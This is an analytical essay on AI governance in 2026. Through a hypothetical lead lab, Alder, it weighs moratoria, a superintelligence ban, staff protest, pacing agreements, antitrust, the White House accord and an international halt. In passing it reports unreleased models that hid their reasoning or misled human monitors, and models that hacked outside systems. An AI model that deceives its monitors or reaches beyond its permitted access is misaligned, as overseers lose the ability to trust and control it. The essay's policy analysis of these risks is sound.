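Polls differ widely on public opposition to data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, found 49 per cent opposed and 30 per cent neutral. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 28 per cent were opposed and 37 per cent in favour. Support in that poll fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 a month to people's electricity bills, and to 12 per cent at $50. A company could win back some of these people by paying for the extra power, but that would not reassure those who fear the AI itself.

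In March, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. A halt would hardly affect Alder's half-month of use, because the finished system runs on chips Alder already has. It would affect the next system more, and would also slow Birch if Birch builds in the United States. A halt could also make chips scarcer inside each company. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company in that position may be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

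Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough on its own. A court can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but the people asking for the order generally have to show that harm is likely, and most of the evidence would be on Alder's servers.

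A boycott would cost Alder revenue but would not affect a system that it used only for its own research. Investors can also be hard to win over. The day before Anthropic's listing, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless, and the physicist Max Tegmark urged investors to think about their loved ones, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The record offering went ahead the next day. Protests after every public release might lead Alder to keep more of its work internal, where outsiders know least about it.

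### The bill to ban superintelligence

A law could also cover internal use. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would do this, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They say it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. They say it would also forbid any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

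Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The summary mentions no exemption for aligned systems. Its definition depends on what a system can do, so Alder would have to destroy its system even with a perfect safety case. The summary doesn't distinguish between systems that people can control and those they can't, although Sanders says in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". There are good reasons to base the ban on capability alone. Regulators can measure capability more easily than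 alignment, and a thief or new management could remove Alder's safeguards. The definition is also so broad that the agency might decide it covers models already on sale.

A ban's effect on safety would depend on which projects obeyed it. In an earlier example, deploying Alder's system cut the total risk from 50 per cent to 19 because it made Birch's system less dangerous. A ban that stopped both projects would be better still. But if Birch were abroad, a ban could stop only Alder, which would leave the risk at 50 per cent. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but those would take far longer to reach than Alder's lead would last.

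Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear when it was announced, and the bill had not become law by December. Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterms, which made some kind of safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto a ban, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Industry figures, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, also put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates, according to The Star.

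In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Alder could probably still search for security holes under such a law, but it could not use its system for alignment research if lawmakers counted that as building a better AI. Either bill could also backfire before it passed by giving a project that expects a ban a reason to deploy sooner.

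### Staff who protest or leave

Employees of AI companies know more than voters and can act sooner. The 1,224 who signed the July letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. Both companies welcomed the letter, which required no immediate sacrifice from them.

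On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake, and that he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time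 senior staff who were staying agreed in public.

Workers at several companies then urged their executives to pause, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Within days, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could join a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei published his call for one. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, so the protest may only have led these executives to say sooner what they were already inclined to say.

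Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week. She asked people who were thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". If a quarter of the people checking the system at Alder left on the first day, the rest would need about 40 days to do a month's work, and Alder would lose ten of its fifteen days of use. The most worried would probably leave first, so those remaining would be more willing to approve the system. Staff who stayed and refused to sign the safety case might do more to stop a bad deployment than those who left.

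Safety researchers who stay at an AI company also face risks. In October, OpenAI fired three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then published a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. OpenAI agreed with them about preserving the ability to monitor models. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute because the evidence is confidential.

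In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Staff warned that the models were too dangerous to release, and some insiders wanted all new training to stop. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

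Six days later, Amodei's essay on Anthropic's training delay confirmed some of what the staff had said, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### Whether a project may decide for everyone

Coxon objects to private companies deciding alone, and his objection would remain even if Alder's technique worked perfectly. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries his resignation thread in Turkish. In the thread, he calls joining the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's staff chat on Slack.

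The argument from consent is that people may gamble with their own lives but need permission to gamble with anyone else's. Even in Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery, a surgeon who is sure that an operation is the patient's best hope still needs the patient's consent, and the patient may refuse for bad reasons. If Alder deploys a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it imposes that risk on everyone without their consent, while its shareholders receive the profits.

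Taken strictly, this argument would rule out too much, including driving, air travel and power stations, which all put strangers at risk without asking each of them. Most people accept this because the risks are small, they share in the benefits, their representatives make the rules, and anyone who is hurt can claim compensation. Alder could share the benefits, but its risk is enormous and there might be nobody left to compensate. Alder would have to make the risk far smaller or get permission from a body with the right to give it.

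Bostrom's point that delay leads to deaths also bears on consent, because the people who die while Alder waits have not agreed to the wait either. An 80-year-old with cancer might accept a 10 per cent risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, but Alder's decision would apply to both. Waiting therefore needs a justification too. This does not entitle Alder to make the choice, just as having a ward full of dying patients does not entitle a surgeon to operate on people in the street.

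The danger from Birch gives Alder a better excuse for acting without public consent. Someone who sees a fire spreading may break into a neighbour's house to put it out without finding the owner first. But that excuse depends on having no time to ask. Alder has known for years that it might face this decision, so it could have asked the public before it had a finished system to protect.

How much permission Alder needs also depends on whether the people affected can opt out. If Alder finds security flaws and sends repairs to the software's owners, each owner can decline them, but nobody can opt out of the effects if Alder destroys its rivals' chips, even if that makes the world safer. Benefits differ in the same way, since a person can turn down a new medicine but not an economy in which AI does most of the work.

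### Asking the public without losing the lead

The main proposals for public authorisation differ over whether AI development can continue by default. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, and to let the government block training or releases, so a company could go ahead unless officials stopped it. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The Sanders and Casar bill would stop advanced development until a new agency was ready, and no agency could permit superintelligence. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's rules would impose fixed costs that only large companies can afford.

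In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that people, institutions and societies, not only AI companies, should shape the future. They support an international organisation that could help the world slow AI development when necessary. But the plan also commits OpenAI to building an automated AI researcher and giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", so the public would have more say over how fast AI is developed than over what gets built. Any national vote would also exclude most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. The US Congress, for example, represents only about 4 per cent of them.

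People can't meaningfully agree to a deployment unless they know what the system can do, how it might fail and how good the evidence is. If Alder gives the public this information, Birch gets it too. Public debate also takes time. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no new law in response, and Alder's whole lead, after accounting for leaks, is about thirteen weeks.

Secrecy may affect public opinion long before a vote. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but admit their fears in private. If he is right, voters have been judging the companies' plans on a milder account of the danger than the one these insiders believe.

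A legislature could reduce this conflict by debating the rules before any project is ready. It could decide in public how much risk is acceptable, which uses need permission and who checks the evidence. Inspectors with access to the secret material could then apply those rules within weeks, and Alder would reveal little to Birch. But the public would have approved a system years before anyone could describe it, and would have to rely on the inspectors to report whether the finished system differed from what people had expected.

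## Acting together instead of alone

Alder could also ask Birch to give up the race and help, agree on common rules with its rivals, join a larger project, or support a halt that binds everyone. Each option would affect Alder's lead, the safety of Birch's system and how concentrated power becomes.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI once made the kind of promise that Alder would want from Birch. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

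If Birch keeps such a promise and the next project, Cedar, is three months behind Birch, Alder's lead grows from four months to seven. Alder then has three and a half months to use its system instead of half a month. Birch's engineers could also help with the checking, but Alder would then have to guard against Birch's leaks as well as its own.

The promise is worth more if Alder has an alignment technique. If each system has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, Birch's withdrawal cuts the total risk by 21 percentage points, from 51 per cent to 30. If the technique has already lowered Alder's risk to 10 per cent, the withdrawal cuts the total by 27 points, from 37 per cent to 10. But Birch was the project best able to stop Alder's leaders from abusing their power, so it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a veto over the most dangerous jobs given to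 Alder's system.

The trigger would be hard to apply in a close race. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and two companies that are level can each believe they will finish first. The rival would also have to reveal how close it was, which might encourage everyone else to hurry.

The promise may no longer mean much. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He does not mention the charter or a duty to stop competing, although he promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. In November, OpenAI wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working together on standards. Neither statement withdraws the 2018 promise, but Alder would be unwise to rely on it.

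### Amodei's proposals for a slower race

Common rules would let Birch keep competing but limit how fast anyone could go. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or hacking. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and partly because of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In that incident, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

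His September plan has three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek a verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones. In the second step, companies might agree that any model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before they develop it further. They could also limit the computing power used for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

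In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
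- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the last principle.

Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He supports the wait but wants a longer one. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than let them advance whenever they meet a safety threshold. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about whether a company has met the threshold.

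The wait would still let Alder search for security holes, but would stop Birch from immediately using its new system to build a stronger one. It would not delay Birch's first system. But if the law also made Birch test that system for two months before deployment, Alder would have two and a half months of use instead of half a month. If a proven technique were available, legislators could go further and require every developer to use it. Without one, they can require tests but cannot tell a company that fails them how to make its system safe.

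### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree not to cross certain capability limits until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, then:

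log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

A lower figure means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, a model that scores 0.99 typically gives the correct next piece of code a probability of about 37 per cent. That probability rises to about 47 per cent at 0.76 and 50 per cent at 0.69.

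Small differences on this scale may therefore separate very different systems. If two companies tested the same model on different text, their scores could easily differ by more than 0.06, the gap between 0.76 and 0.70. Pachocki acknowledges both this problem and the fact that training a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop at the limit and still build a much more powerful system.

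The first safety condition would concern monitoring. Alder's system might fail it despite being aligned, for example if the system did most of its reasoning in a form that nobody could read. If instead Alder's technique were the only way to meet the condition, only Alder could cross the limit, and a rule meant to slow everyone would give Alder a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Governments could avoid this by making Alder license the technique to any developer that accepted the same inspections.

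The proposals differ most in who would enforce them.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What would happen to a company that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agreement among companies | The companies themselves, helped by evaluators' reports | No stated penalty |
| Amodei's legislation | Government agencies | Officials could block the training, internal use or release |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet named | No stated penalty |

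International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. Amodei's legislation is stronger on enforcement, but Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that its risk assessments and tests would effectively constrain companies. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Companies could write penalties into a private contract, but their agreement would then look even more like a cartel.

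### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of many joint ventures against the harm to competition. But they treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might see a pacing agreement this way. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

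The form of the agreement would matter, because companies that jointly pay for safety research but set their own timetables are in a much better position than companies that agree to slow down together.

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI within a week of Amodei's September essay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the companies largely formed an illegal pact on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement to carry it out. Even so, the suit shows the legal risk of a more definite deal, since people who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

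Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He feared they wanted to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

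The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of collaboration. A 2014 government statement makes it fairly safe for competitors to share technical information about cyber threats, and a former head of antitrust enforcement says that real safety collaboration needs no antitrust exemption. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

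A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) describes how the department relaunched this service on 8 July and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Such a letter can reassure a company only about the department's present intentions, and it does not stop customers from suing.

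Alder could probably explain its technique to Birch without much legal risk. It would benefit most from giving Birch the technique in exchange for Birch launching later, but a court might well find that agreement illegal. A law requiring both projects to wait would avoid this problem because the projects wouldn't have to agree on anything with each other. Congress would have to pass the law long before Alder finished its system.

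### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

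The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

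Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties. It does not limit the pace of development, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could claim to comply.

The four layers also depend on managers acting on bad news. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could have ignored an internal team's warnings under the accord too. A board committee that received the same warnings would be more likely to get executives to act, if it was willing to overrule them.

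Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". It could expand somewhat, because one clause commits the companies to meeting regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* also says that governments may later turn the controls into law.

The accord would be useful to Alder mainly as a place to present the technique. If the companies adopted the technique as a best practice, Birch's auditor could check whether Birch was using it and tell the board if it was not. But Birch's board could still decide to launch, and Chinese developers would not take part. The accord also would not lengthen the lead or add much to anyone's power.

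### One project or several

A joint project would lengthen Alder's lead by absorbing its closest rivals. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean against a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate power. If several companies have similar systems, customers and officials can turn to another when one behaves badly, and each company can use its own AI to examine the others' claims. A single project would remove these checks unless its founders built in replacements.

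A good alignment technique weakens the safety case for merging. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, and there is also a 2 per cent chance that somebody uses AI to seize power. Merging the five leaves only one 10 per cent risk but raises the chance of a seizure of power to 15 per cent. Now suppose Alder's technique cuts the misalignment risk of any project that uses it to 2 per cent. The total risk of either disaster is:

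| | Five projects | One joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the technique | 42% | 24% |
| Every project uses the technique | 11% | 17% |

Without the technique, the joint project is safer than five separate ones because fewer groups can make a fatal mistake, but once the technique is in use, the danger of giving one group so much power matters more. With these invented figures, five projects are safer only if all of them use the technique, whereas in a joint project only its own managers need to be persuaded to use it.

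An international project might reduce the danger that one country uses the system against the rest. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to build and run a global satellite network. The United States led it and held most of the votes at first, but other members shared its ownership and income. American leaders gave up some control and gained partners for a system they might otherwise have had to build alone.

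A joint project in which some countries have more say than others is easier to imagine than one in which all have an equal say, because the country with the best AI would have to agree to join and might not accept equal terms. But a country without much influence in the project may build its own. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A rival AI project would be more dangerous than a rival satellite network because it could restart the race.

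*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes to prevent this by allowing only one international body to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. Alder would no longer need a lead over Birch, because Birch would have to stop, but the consortium would take over Alder's decisions too. A theft or corrupt leadership could then compromise the world's only advanced project. The ban would also need the same inspections as a complete halt.

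### A verified international halt

MIRI's governance researchers would rather have no such project for now. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared a halt with an American national project, light regulation and a balance of mutual sabotage, and preferred the halt. Scher and colleagues then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more dangerous AI but let people keep using safe existing systems.

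The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at registered sites where inspectors could monitor them. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

These limits are low enough to make small-scale cheating slow. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need:

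10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take only three days, so inspectors would mainly need to find large clusters. Large clusters need a lot of power and equipment, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

Research is harder to inspect than chips. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, a run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as GPT-4 after about three years. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but a few researchers could work without a facility visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective and that governments lacked the political will for it. The problem has grown since 2025, because people have downloaded far more capable models that no treaty can recall. The largest of these models are still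 easier to control than their availability suggests, since the recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least four times as many chips as an owner could keep unregistered.

A country might also cheat because it expects others to. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project. A project that needs a year has about a 7 per cent chance of finishing undetected, but one that needs three months has a 51 per cent chance. A halt is therefore more stable if it begins while everyone is still far from superintelligence. If governments wait until projects like Alder's are almost finished, the last few months of work may be easy to hide.

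Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A verified halt that included China would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party, which would show how much his opposition depends on China.

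Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety work needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's *AI 2040* scenario puts international coordination first.

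The two governments have taken a much smaller step. Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

An alignment technique could make a halt either easier to end or harder to keep. Negotiators could list the tests the technique must pass before the halt ends, instead of saying only that the halt will last until someone learns to build superintelligence safely. Inspectors from every side could try to break the technique. Alder would no longer have to finish its checks in a month, because the treaty would hold Birch back while Alder continued them.

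But if only Alder's government has the technique, it may stop fearing its own system, and that fear was one of its reasons for accepting the halt. Other governments could then expect it to cheat, and could start secret projects of their own. Alder would have to share the technique with the inspectors early enough for every side to test it, and governments would still have to agree on who could use the first system built with it.
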